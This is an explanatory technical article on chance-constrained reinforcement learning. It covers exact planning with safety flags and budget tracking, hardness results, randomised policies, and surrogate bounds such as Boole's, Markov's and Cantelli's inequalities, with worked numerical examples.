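# Chance-constrained reinforcement learning: model-based and model-free methods, and the problem of many constraints

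## Chance constraints in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial. It acts, observes what happens, receives a number as reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. The agent can therefore learn behaviour that brings high reward on most runs and crashes on the rest. In chance-constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must still maximise reward, but the probability of an unsafe outcome must be no higher than a stated limit, for instance a collision on at most 5% of runs.

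Chance-constrained reinforcement learning is usually applied to power grids, chemical plants, vehicles and robots, where some risk is unavoidable and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small drone in simulation to fly between waypoints without collisions and then flew the real drone. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, tested their algorithms on controlling energy storage in a benchmark power grid.

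### The decision process underneath

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ and the agent picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on sₜ and aₜ, and the agent receives a reward rₜ. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't help predict what comes next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs in one run of the agent.

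An agent's policy, π, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The environment is usually random and the policy may be too, so a single policy can produce many different trajectories. Safety therefore depends on the whole distribution of trajectories, and each constraint below limits a different feature of that distribution.

The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

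R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. With γ = 1, rewards count equally whenever they arrive. The standard objective, J(π), is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces.

The agent rarely knows the transition probabilities in advance. A model-based method estimates them from data, then computes a good policy for the estimated model, while a model-free method improves the policy directly from sampled trajectories. Lu and Yi present an algorithm of each kind in one paper. Their model-based algorithm samples a batch of next states for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and plans with those estimates. Their model-free algorithm runs the policy and updates it using the resulting trajectories.

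Most model-free methods in this field rely on the policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, say), and the learner needs to know in which direction to move them. Mestres and colleagues give the formula in a general form:

∇E[G] = E[ Σₜ (G − bₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here G is any bounded score of the whole trajectory, and bₜ is a baseline, a reference value computed from what happened before the action aₜ. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Following the gradient raises the probability of actions that occurred in high-scoring trajectories and lowers it for the others. The transition probabilities do not appear on the right-hand side, so a learner with no model can estimate the gradient by averaging over runs. The result is the ordinary policy gradient if G is the return, and the direction that makes safe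 trajectories more likely if G is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for an unsafe one.

### Limiting the average, limiting the probability

Safety enters through a second signal beside the reward, a cost c(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ 0 at each step. It might measure overload on a power line or time spent too close to an obstacle. The total cost of a trajectory is C = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ), built exactly like the return. The most common safety condition is the expected-cost constraint, which limits the average of that total:

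E[C] ≤ d

An MDP with such a condition is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). CMDPs are popular largely because they are convenient to work with. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that average cost has the same mathematical structure as average reward, so a learner can treat a weighted sum of the two as a new reward. When the transition probabilities are known, the problem reduces to a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

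The trouble is that an average says little about rare events. A policy can keep the average overload low and still black out the grid now and then. The chance constraint limits how often that happens:

Pr(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

The total cost C must stay within the budget d with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk limit. A policy's violation probability is the probability that C exceeds d under that policy. An MDP with this kind of constraint is called a chance-constrained Markov decision process (CCMDP). *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that some authors in operations research also use this name for problems where the cost or reward parameters themselves are uncertain, which is different from randomness in a trajectory's total cost.

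A made-up example illustrates how much the two constraints can differ. It compares three policies by the total cost of their trajectories, with a budget of d = 2 and a risk limit of δ = 0.05.

| Policy | Total cost C | Average cost | Pr(C > 2) | Average at most 2? | Pr(C > 2) at most 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| B | 0 with probability 0.9, 10 with probability 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | yes | no |
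| C | 0 with probability 0.96, 100 with probability 0.04 | 4 | 0.04 | no | yes |

Policies A and B have the same average cost, so any expected-cost constraint either accepts both or rejects both. Yet B exceeds the budget on one run in ten, twice as often as the risk limit allows. Policy C fails the expected-cost constraint but satisfies the chance constraint, even though its bad runs cost fifty times the budget. It would still satisfy the chance constraint if those runs cost a million instead of 100, because that constraint limits only the frequency of violations. Neither constraint therefore implies the other at the same d. Mestres and colleagues note that a suitably chosen cost function can make an expected-cost constraint strong enough to imply a probabilistic one, but that the two formulations are still not equivalent. A designer who cares about both the frequency and the size of violations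 has to impose both constraints, and only A satisfies both.

### What an optimiser does with permitted failures

Because a chance constraint ignores the size of a violation, it does not further restrict a trajectory that will count as a failure anyway. The optimiser is then free to choose whatever behaviour gives that trajectory the best objective value.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give a one-step example. Doing nothing is free but always ends unsafe. Acting costs 1 and ends safe half the time. Suppose the requirement is a safe probability of at least 0.25 at the lowest average cost. The unique optimum is to toss a coin between acting and doing nothing, which gives exactly 25% safety at an average cost of 0.5. Always acting would have given 50%. (Cost here is the thing the agent minimises, in the role that reward plays elsewhere,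 and safety is a separate condition.)

The same thing happens at a larger scale. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to get past obstacles to a target within 15 time steps, with probability at least 0.6 and as little driving effort as possible. In one of four obstacle layouts, the optimal policy under the standard formulation used an average effort of 0.68 on failed runs and 16.23 on successful ones. On many of the failed runs the robot stayed near the start, which took almost no effort and used up the permitted 40% of failures. On the remaining runs it took a long, safe route.

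Their alternative counts only the effort of trajectories that are meant to finish safely. In the same layout, the average effort of successful runs fell to 14.31, while that of failed runs rose to 6.75 because failures were now mostly real attempts that went wrong. The gain depends on the layout and was close to zero in the simplest one (16.38 against 16.23). Whether giving up is a defect depends on the application. Trading violations for savings is reasonable for a building that may occasionally be 26 °C instead of 23 °C, but the fuel saved by an aircraft that crashes is irrelevant.

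### Safe at every step

In robotics the unsafe outcome is often a place rather than a sum: the robot touches the wall, or it does not. The joint chance constraint covers this case. Over a horizon of N steps it requires

Pr(sₜ is safe for every t = 1, …, N) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability on the left is the policy's safe probability, which *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes as p_s. The violation probability is 1 − p_s.

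A joint chance constraint covers the whole run, whereas a constraint on each step separately is much weaker because it does not guarantee the same probability of safety over the run. If every step were safe with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a run of 20 steps would be safe throughout with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Successive states in a real process are not independent, so the actual probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

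The joint form is a special case of the constraint on total cost: charge a cost of 1 in every unsafe state and set the budget d to 0. Both versions share the property that makes them awkward, which is that safety belongs to the trajectory as a whole and not to any single step. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) describes the joint constraint as generally nonconvex and intractable. (Nonconvex means that a point halfway between two acceptable solutions need not be acceptable, which defeats many standard optimisation methods.)

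### Where the idea came from

Chance constraints are much older than their use in reinforcement learning. Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* for planning over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. Their problem was already sequential, since they sought decision rules and not a single decision. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they described the approach as permitting violations up to specified probability limits, and studied when such a problem has an equivalent with no random elements. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, constrained the probability that several conditions hold together, rather than the probability of each one separately.

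Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005) is an early work on chance constraints in reinforcement learning. Most earlier risk-sensitive methods dealt with the variability of the return, but Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, such as a temperature at which a chemical plant may explode. They thought the return, which measures the yield in a chemical plant, should not also include the cost of an explosion, especially when lives are at stake. They also argued that a large negative reward for errors tends to produce a policy that avoids them but leaves the size of the remaining risk unknown.

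Geibel and Wysotzki's main application was a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow near a target rate while random inflows changed the tank's level and the concentrations of two substances. All three quantities had to stay within their intervals at every time step with probability at least p, so the constraint was joint across the quantities and across time. Li and colleagues had earlier solved a simpler version that involved only the level, assuming linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm required neither assumption, only simulated or recorded data. However, it was a heuristic, and they could not guarantee that it would converge for continuous states like those of the tank.

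They ended each run at the first error and assigned that error a cost of 1. The total cost of a run is then either 0 or 1, so its average is exactly the probability of an error. This turns a chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint, but only if the cost is not discounted. With γ = 0.9, an error at step 50 would add only about 0.005 to the total cost, and a policy that reliably failed late would look safe.

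### Worst-case and almost-sure constraints

Two standards are stricter than a risk limit above zero. One is the worst-case criterion, which ignores probabilities and ranks policies by their worst possible outcome. Geibel and Wysotzki showed that this criterion can be uninformative, using a grid of 36 squares where an agent had to reach a goal square and squares along two edges were errors. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. Under any policy, a long enough run of wrong moves could lead to an error square, so all policies had the same worst case and ranked equally.

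The almost-sure constraint is a chance constraint with a risk limit of zero: Pr(C ≤ d) = 1. Of the three policies in the table, only A satisfies it. In many systems no policy does. For example, the random disturbances to the robot in Schmid and colleagues' simulations are Gaussian and so have no upper bound, which means there is always some chance that one pushes the robot into an obstacle.

Where a zero limit is achievable, meeting it usually reduces reward, as Wachi and colleagues observe of almost-sure constraints in general. The reduction can be small. On the small grid, the policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442, about 4% less than the 0.46 of the policy that ignored risk. Even so, the policy that ignored risk exceeded the chosen risk limit of 0.13 from two of the starting squares.

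Wachi and colleagues sort the constraints in the literature into seven forms. Three limit the average total cost, the average (discounted) number of visits to unsafe states, or the average cost at each step. Three require safety with probability 1, either for the total cost or at every step. The seventh, the joint chance constraint, is the only form with an adjustable probability. Their list omits the chance constraint on total cost with δ above zero, which an earlier survey, *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021), includes.

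Research has also focused more on average costs than on chance constraints. Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work lists 22 papers for the limit on average total cost and 4 for the joint chance constraint. They chose which papers to include, and newer work has appeared since, but the imbalance helps explain why so many methods for chance constraints are adapted from methods for averages.

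### One constraint for each group

So far there has been one condition with one risk limit. Lu and Yi define the CCMDP more generally, with m chance constraints, each with its own cost function, budget and risk limit, all of which the policy must satisfy. The same pattern yields the group-level chance constraint. For groups k = 1, …, K, such as patients of different ages or districts on one power grid, it reads

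Pr(Cₖ ≤ dₖ | group k) ≥ 1 − δₖ for every k

Here Cₖ is the total cost to group k. If each trajectory belongs to one group, as when a trajectory is the treatment of one patient, the probability is taken over only that group's trajectories. If every trajectory affects all the groups, as on the power grid, the probability is taken over all trajectories, and only the cost differs between groups.

An overall constraint does not protect each group. Suppose that one group accounts for 5% of trajectories, and that all of its trajectories and no others violate the safety condition. The overall violation probability is then 0.05, which satisfies a constraint with δ = 0.05. The group-level constraint rules this out, but it requires a reliable estimate of the violation probability in each group, which is difficult to obtain for a small group because it has few trajectories.

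## Planning under a chance constraint when the model is known

A chance constraint makes planning harder even when the planner knows every transition probability. An expected-cost constraint is much easier to handle because it keeps the problem linear. Exact methods for chance constraints recover some of that linear structure by adding a little memory to the state.

### A linear program over visit frequencies

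For a given policy, let x(s, a) be the average discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The average return is then the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a) over all state-action pairs, and the average total cost is the sum of c(s, a) x(s, a). Both are linear in x. So is the condition that ties x to the environment, which is that every visit to a state must come from somewhere:

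Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in s. Maximising the return over non-negative x, subject to these equations and an average cost of at most d, is a linear program. Its solution gives the policy, which in state s takes each action a with a probability proportional to x(s, a).

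A chance constraint doesn't fit into this program, because visit frequencies do not determine how the cost falls across trajectories. Take a made-up run of two steps. At each step the agent either works, at a cost of 1, or rests for free. There is no discounting and the budget is 1, so only working twice exceeds it. Each of these policies works with probability one half at each step:

| Policy | Average cost | Violation probability |
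|---|---|---|
| Toss a new coin at each step to decide whether to work | 1 | 0.25 |
| Toss one coin at the start, then work at both steps or at neither | 1 | 0.50 |
| Toss one coin at the start, then work at exactly one of the two steps | 1 | 0 |

All three have the same x, so no constraint on x can tell them apart.

The same example shows why the feasible set is nonconvex. The plans "work, then rest" and "rest, then work" both have a violation probability of 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that works with probability one half at each step, independently. This policy exceeds the budget on a quarter of runs, so it violates a risk limit of 0.1 that both plans satisfy. Tossing a coin once before the run and following the chosen plan to the end instead keeps the violation probability at 0. Mixing whole policies this way always averages their violation probabilities, and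 exact planning methods use this property.

### A flag for broken safety

Dynamic programming, the standard way to plan with a known model, works backwards from the last step and computes the best achievable result from each state onwards. The current state must therefore contain everything that matters for the future. Under a joint chance constraint it does not, because a robot's current position may be safe but does not show whether the robot hit a wall earlier.

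Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solved this problem by adding one bit to the state. This flag, f, starts at 1 if the first state is safe, drops to 0 when the trajectory enters an unsafe state, and never returns to 1. It ends at 1 only if the whole trajectory was safe, so its average final value is the safe probability p_s. Like Geibel and Wysotzki's error cost, the flag turns the chance constraint into a constraint on an average. The new problem has at most twice as many states as the original.

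To solve the new problem, Schmid and colleagues attach a weight λ to safety (a Lagrange multiplier) and minimise the average control cost minus λ times p_s. For a fixed λ the backward calculation is routine. It starts from

J(s, f, N) = final cost of s − λf

and then, at each earlier step t, picks the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and average future value:

J(s, f, t) = minₐ [ ℓ(s, a) + average of J(s′, f′, t + 1) ]

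where ℓ(s, a) is the cost of one step. A larger λ never gives a less safe policy, so the planner can search by bisection, halving the range of candidate values each time.

Often no single value of λ gives exactly the required safe probability. The policy is safer than necessary just above some critical value and not safe enough just below it. The planner keeps both policies and picks one at random before each run. If their safe probabilities are 0.98 and 0.94 and the requirement is 0.95, it should pick the less safe policy with probability 0.75. Schmid and colleagues proved that such a mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal, as long as each can use the flag.

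Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, then wrote the problem as a linear program and proved that the resulting policy is optimal. So for a joint constraint over time, with finitely many states and a finite horizon, one bit of memory is enough to restore the convenient structure of the CMDP.

### Tracking the remaining budget

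When the constraint limits total cost, the risk of exceeding the budget depends on how much of it is left, so one bit is not enough. Budget augmentation adds the remaining budget b to the state. The value of b starts at d, and each step subtracts the discounted cost γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ). The policy can then depend on the original state, the remaining budget and the time.

Let q(s, b, t) be the probability that the allowance has fallen below zero by the end of the run, starting from state s with allowance b at time t. If the policy takes action a in that situation, then

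q(s, b, t) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − γᵗc(s, a), t + 1)

At the end of the run, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman recursion like those that dynamic programming solves for rewards, except that it computes a violation probability backwards in time. Lu and Yi proved that, with the allowance rounded as described below, this probability depends on the past only through the state, the allowance and the time.

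A small invented problem shows the recursion at work. A machine runs for three steps. At each step it can run fast, which earns 3 and overheats the machine with probability 0.2, or slowly, which earns 1 and never overheats it. The budget is one overheating per run, and the risk limit is 0.05. Nothing else about the machine changes, so q depends only on the allowance and the time. If the machine always runs fast, the violation probabilities are:

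| Allowance left | After step 3 | Before step 3 | Before step 2 | Before step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.104 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.36 | – |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

The calculation runs from left to right, which is backwards in time. For example, if no allowance is left before step 2, the machine overheats with probability 0.2 and breaks the budget. Otherwise it reaches step 3 with no allowance and a violation probability of 0.2. The violation probability before step 2 is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Before step 1, the violation probability is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.104, about twice the risk limit.

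The same calculation for other policies shows what the extra memory is worth:

| Policy | Violation probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast at steps 1 and 2, slow at step 3, whatever happens | 0.04 | 7.00 |
| Fast until the first overheating, then slow | 0 | 7.88 |
| Fast, except at step 3 after exactly one overheating | 0.04 | 8.36 |
| Always fast | 0.104 | 9.00 |

The first row shows the best schedule that ignores the allowance. A policy that reacts to the allowance earns more without ever exceeding the budget. The best deterministic policy within the risk limit earns 8.36.

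In Lu and Yi's setting, runs never end and the allowance can take infinitely many values, so they need to shrink the table. They cut off each trajectory once the remaining discounted cost is small enough and set aside part of the budget to cover it. They also round the starting budget down and every charge up, so any policy that passes the rounded test satisfies the original constraint. With γ = 0.9, step costs of at most 1 and 0.1 set aside for the tail, their formula gives a cut-off after 47 steps. If the budget grid has a spacing of 0.01, the test may count a trajectory as a violation even if its cost is up to 0.57 below the budget. A finer grid reduces this error but enlarges the table, and adding constraints enlarges it much faster because each needs its own allowance. When the transitions are unknown, Lu and Yi replace the average over next states with the worst average consistent with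 their data.

### What remains hard

Computing the violation probability of one policy is easier than finding the best policy. Lu and Yi show that exact planning over deterministic policies is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on all problems unless P = NP. Their proof turns the knapsack problem, in which the task is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, into a CCMDP.

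Any knapsack problem can be written as a planning problem in which the agent walks along a chain with one state per item. At each state it either skips the item or takes it, earning the item's value as reward and adding its weight as cost. Lu and Yi scale the rewards and costs to cancel the discounting. Nothing in the chain is random, so a deterministic policy's violation probability is either 0 or 1. For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, such a policy is therefore feasible exactly when the items it takes fit in the knapsack, and a planner that always found the best feasible one would solve every knapsack problem.

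This construction involves no randomness, so it works equally well for an expected-cost constraint over deterministic policies. Allowing randomised policies removes the hardness in the expected-cost case, because the linear program then applies, but not under a chance constraint. If the items don't all fit, the best randomised policy takes every item with probability δ, which uses up the permitted violations, and otherwise packs the best set that fits. Finding this policy still requires solving the knapsack problem.

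The problem is hard because the remaining budget must be tracked exactly. Forty items can be combined in about a trillion ways, and each combination may leave a different remaining budget. Rounding merges most of these values. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses rounding for a related requirement, that the accumulated cost never exceeds the budget. It proves that computing even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general, apart from trivial cases. If the agent may exceed the budget by a small margin, the paper's algorithms achieve the optimal value in polynomial time, provided that the largest possible costs are not too big.

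McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, went further for costs that a planner can compute recursively over both time and states. His algorithm finds near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time under expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints, none of which has an adjustable risk limit. Lu and Yi allow such a limit, but they assume that a suitable planner exists and make no claim about its running time.

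### Why a coin toss can help

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under a chance constraint, the best deterministic policy may leave part of the risk limit unused. The machine's best deterministic policy, for example, has a violation probability of 0.04, below the limit of 0.05. Using "always fast" on about 16% of runs and that policy on the rest raises the violation probability to exactly 0.05 and the average reward from 8.36 to 8.46. The search over λ switches between these same two policies.

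Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied this effect for continuous states and actions. Their constraint requires that whenever the agent is in a safe state, it stays safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved that some optimal policy needs at most two actions in each state and a coin flip to choose between them. The actions and the coin's bias may depend on the state.

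Geometrically, each action in a given state is a point, with its violation probability on the horizontal axis and its long-run value on the vertical axis. Choosing randomly between two actions, with suitable probabilities, reaches any point on the line segment between them. The best value achievable at a given risk limit lies on the upper edge of the region that such mixtures fill, and two actions are enough to reach any point on that edge. When the risk limit is 0, only actions with zero violation probability are allowed, so a deterministic policy suffices.

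Computing these state-dependent coins is intractable in practice, so Shen and colleagues use a simpler algorithm. They draw risk limits at random, train a separate policy for each with an existing method, and estimate every policy's reward and safe probability. A small linear program then finds the best weights for combining the policies. At most two policies need nonzero weight, so one fixed coin is enough to choose between them. This mixture can beat the best single policy where the curve of best reward against risk limit is convex, because a straight line between two points on the curve then lies above it.

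The linear program averages the rewards and safe probabilities of two complete policies, which is correct if the agent tosses the coin once per run. In the paper's procedure, however, the agent tosses it again at every step. As the example with working and resting showed, this can change the violation probability, so the linear program's guarantee does not directly apply to the procedure.

Their clearest gain comes from a simulation of a point travelling from one corner of a plane to a goal, past two circular danger zones. At a violation probability of 17%, the deterministic policy went around both zones and earned a mean reward of 0.8667, while the flipping-based policy earned 1.8259. The flipping-based policy sometimes took the risky route between the zones and compensated with a more cautious detour on other runs. The advantage disappeared at a violation probability of about 22%, where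 the deterministic policy could take the middle route too. The size of the gain depends on how good the deterministic policies were, which Shen and colleagues obtained with a heuristic that enlarged the danger zones by varying amounts.

Shen and colleagues also tested the idea with four existing algorithms on two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Mixing raised the reward only where the reward curve was convex, as the theory predicts. But these algorithms limit average cost, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about chance constraints. They did check, using 25 trajectories, that collisions became more frequent as the average cost rose. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training several policies, and nobody knows whether the curve is convex until enough of them are trained.

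### Giving up, and how to discourage it

Mixing policies also has a drawback. In 2023 Schmid and colleagues warned that optimal policies under joint chance constraints can be "controversial", because if every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the optimum may favour actions that probably violate the constraint. Even without mixing, the machine's best deterministic policy behaves a little like this. At step 3 it runs slowly after one overheating but fast after two, because running slowly can no longer keep that run safe.

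The one-step example from the previous section is the extreme case, because the standard formulation makes it optimal to give up on half of the runs. In 2026, Schmid and colleagues proposed an alternative that gives each trajectory a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its cost and its contribution to safety. Unsafe trajectories get a weight of 0, so failing at a low cost no longer lowers the objective.

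In the example, acting costs 1 and ends safely half the time, and the required safe probability is 0.25. If safe trajectories are given a weight of one half, a policy that always acts contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to safety, which meets the requirement exactly, at a weighted cost of 0.25. Tossing a coin between acting and doing nothing, with full weight on the safe trajectories, gives the same safety contribution and weighted cost. The remedy therefore removes the incentive to give up but does not rule out giving up. To break the tie, Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation that selects the safest of the optimal policies, which here is always acting, with a safe probability of 0.5. They found no appreciable ties in their larger simulations.

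If every safe trajectory had full weight, the optimiser could drop a high-cost trajectory from the average by making it unsafe. The method therefore also ignores safe trajectories whose cost is above a threshold, so the optimiser gains nothing by turning them into failures. Applying the threshold requires the total cost at the end of the run, so the state must include the accumulated cost as well as a record of safety.

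In their opening demonstration with the delivery robot, which covered 1,000 simulated runs, the average driving effort of successful runs was 21.8 under the standard formulation and 19.7 under the new one, a reduction of about 10%. On the four obstacle layouts mentioned in the previous section, Schmid and colleagues also solved the new formulation with reinforcement learning. The average effort of successful runs was as follows:

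| Layout | Standard formulation, dynamic programming | Safe runs only, dynamic programming | Safe runs only, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

With dynamic programming, the remedy reduced the effort of successful runs by between 1% and 24% compared with the standard formulation. With reinforcement learning, it increased their effort in three layouts. In the layout with a slit, the learned policy never took the shortcut through the slit. The learner received its reward for safety only at the end of runs in which the robot reached the target. Because this feedback was sparse, Schmid and colleagues first trained the learner to be as safe as possible and then lowered λ until the probability of safety was close to the required 0.6. They suspect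 that this starting point led to overly cautious routes.

Reinforcement learning outperformed dynamic programming in the simplest layout. This was possible because the dynamic programming was approximate. It divided the plane into cells 0.2 wide and considered only 50 sampled actions.

Dynamic programming was also faster on this problem. It took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ, so trying ten values would take less than 20 minutes, while reinforcement learning took between 91 and 132 minutes. Schmid and colleagues proved that the loss of safety from using a grid shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The robot's position has only two coordinates, and with the accumulated cost the table already had 562,500 entries (50 × 50 × 225). Two more coordinates at the same resolution would bring it to about 1.4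 billion.

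## Surrogate constraints and the conservatism they cause

The exact methods keep the chance constraint and enlarge the state until dynamic programming can handle it. Many learning algorithms instead impose a surrogate constraint, which is easier to work with and guarantees that the chance constraint holds. But the surrogate also rules out some policies that satisfy the chance constraint, often including the best one. Most surrogates come from four standard bounds on the probability that a random quantity is large.

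### Boole's inequality

Under a joint chance constraint, let J_c be the average number of unsafe steps in a run. A run that breaks the safety condition contains at least one unsafe step, and any other run contains none. J_c is therefore at least as large as the violation probability:

1 − p_s ≤ J_c, and so p_s ≥ 1 − J_c

This is a form of Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so requiring J_c ≤ δ keeps the probability of a violation at or below δ. J_c is a sum over time steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. The surrogate is therefore an ordinary expected-cost constraint, and any CMDP algorithm can impose it.

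How conservative the surrogate is depends on how long failures last, because J_c equals the violation probability times the average number of unsafe steps in a failed run. Suppose each failure lasts 10 steps because a robot needs that long to cross a forbidden area. Then J_c ≤ 0.1 requires a violation probability of at most 0.01, which is ten times stricter than the risk limit of 0.1. Raising the limit on J_c to 1 would fix this case but remove the guarantee, since a policy could then fail on every run as long as each failure lasted one step. In a car-following test in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, a policy learned with this surrogate was over 99% safe when 90% was enough.

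The bound is exact when no run contains more than one unsafe step. It is also close when unsafe steps are rare and independent. With 20 steps, each unsafe with probability 0.0025, J_c is 0.05 and the violation probability is 0.0488. In most physical systems, though, an unsafe state tends to follow another unsafe state. Ending each run at the first failure, as Geibel and Wysotzki did, closes the gap but also cuts off any later reward. Charging only for the first unsafe step closes it too, but then the state must include the safety flag from the previous section. (The same inequality can split a joint constraint into separate requirements, at a further cost in conservatism.)

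Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, built a learning method on this bound. They wrote it as a limit on the average probability of being safe over the T + 1 steps of a run:

(1/(T + 1)) Σₜ Pr(sₜ is safe) ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1)

This is the same condition as J_c ≤ δ. With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, it requires the agent to be safe on 99.95% of steps on average. The condition is provably feasible if some policy has a violation probability of at most δ/(T + 1), here 0.0005. This bound allows for the worst case, in which every failure lasts the whole run. If failures are shorter, a policy with a higher violation probability can also meet the condition.

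For runs without an end, Paternain and colleagues discount the unsafe steps and obtain a guarantee only up to a chosen time T. The surrogate then requires

Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ is unsafe) ≤ γᵀδ

The discounting makes this very uneven across time steps. With γ = 0.95 and T = 100, the right-hand side is about 0.006δ, so the probability of an unsafe state can be as high as δ at step 100 but only 0.006δ at step 0, which is about 170 times stricter.

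Paternain and colleagues tested the discounted version on a point moving through a plane with five obstacles, and required a safety probability of 0.999 for each obstacle. The learned policy was safer than required, which they attribute to their training procedure because it may not settle exactly on the limit. The extra safety is therefore not a reliable measure of the surrogate's conservatism. The test was also too small to measure such rare failures well. If each of the 500 evaluations at a checkpoint was a single run, a policy exactly at the limit would have had no failures with probability 0.61.

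### How much reward the step count can cost

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put an upper bound on the reward lost to this surrogate. If a whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, then so is every single step, and the average share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ. The chance constraint therefore lies between two limits on that share: the surrogate's 1 − δ/(T + 1), which is stricter, and 1 − δ, which is looser. The two differ by δT/(T + 1), which leads to

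P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λ̂ δT/(T + 1)

Here P* is the best return under the chance constraint, P̂ is the best return under the surrogate, and λ̂ is the surrogate's optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. The bound assumes that the learner can represent any policy. It is most informative when safety requires giving up little return, because λ̂ is then small.

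For a fixed λ̂, the possible loss shrinks as δ approaches 0, but λ̂ also depends on δ. In a navigation task with five obstacles, the bound on the loss shrank as Chen and colleagues raised the safety level. They saw no such trend in a second task, which had one large obstacle, longer runs and a less flexible type of policy.

On both tasks they also trained two sets of policies, one with a bonus for each safe step and one with a bonus for a completely safe run. They varied the size of the bonus and measured return and safety over 500 runs per policy. At the same measured safety, the policies trained with the safe-run bonus generally earned higher returns. So a designer who loosens the surrogate until the true safety matches the target may still lose reward. A per-step bonus penalises long failures more than short ones, while the chance constraint counts all failures equally.

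### Markov's inequality

When the constraint limits total cost, the simplest surrogate uses only the average. On a run where C exceeds the budget d, the ratio C/d is above 1, and on any other run it is at least 0, because costs are never negative. Averaging over runs gives Markov's inequality:

Pr(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d

The surrogate is therefore E[C] ≤ δd, an expected-cost constraint with a much smaller budget. At δ = 0.05, the average cost can be at most 5% of d. Boole's bound follows from the same argument when C is the number of unsafe steps and d = 1.

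Markov's bound is nearly exact when each run's cost is either zero or just above the budget. It is very loose when every run has about the same cost, well below the budget. Policy A in the first section always has a cost of 1 under a budget of 2, so it never exceeds the budget. But with δ = 0.05, the surrogate allows an average cost of only 0.1, a tenth of policy A's.

### Cantelli's inequality

Using the spread of the cost as well as its average solves the problem with policy A. Let μ be the average of C and σ its standard deviation. For an average below the budget, Cantelli's inequality states that

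Pr(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to (X + u)², where X = C − μ and u ≥ 0. Let λ = d − μ. If X ≥ λ, then (X + u)² ≥ (λ + u)², so the probability that X ≥ λ is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². This bound is smallest at u = σ²/λ, which gives the formula.

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and rearranging gives the surrogate:

μ + √((1 − δ)/δ) σ ≤ d

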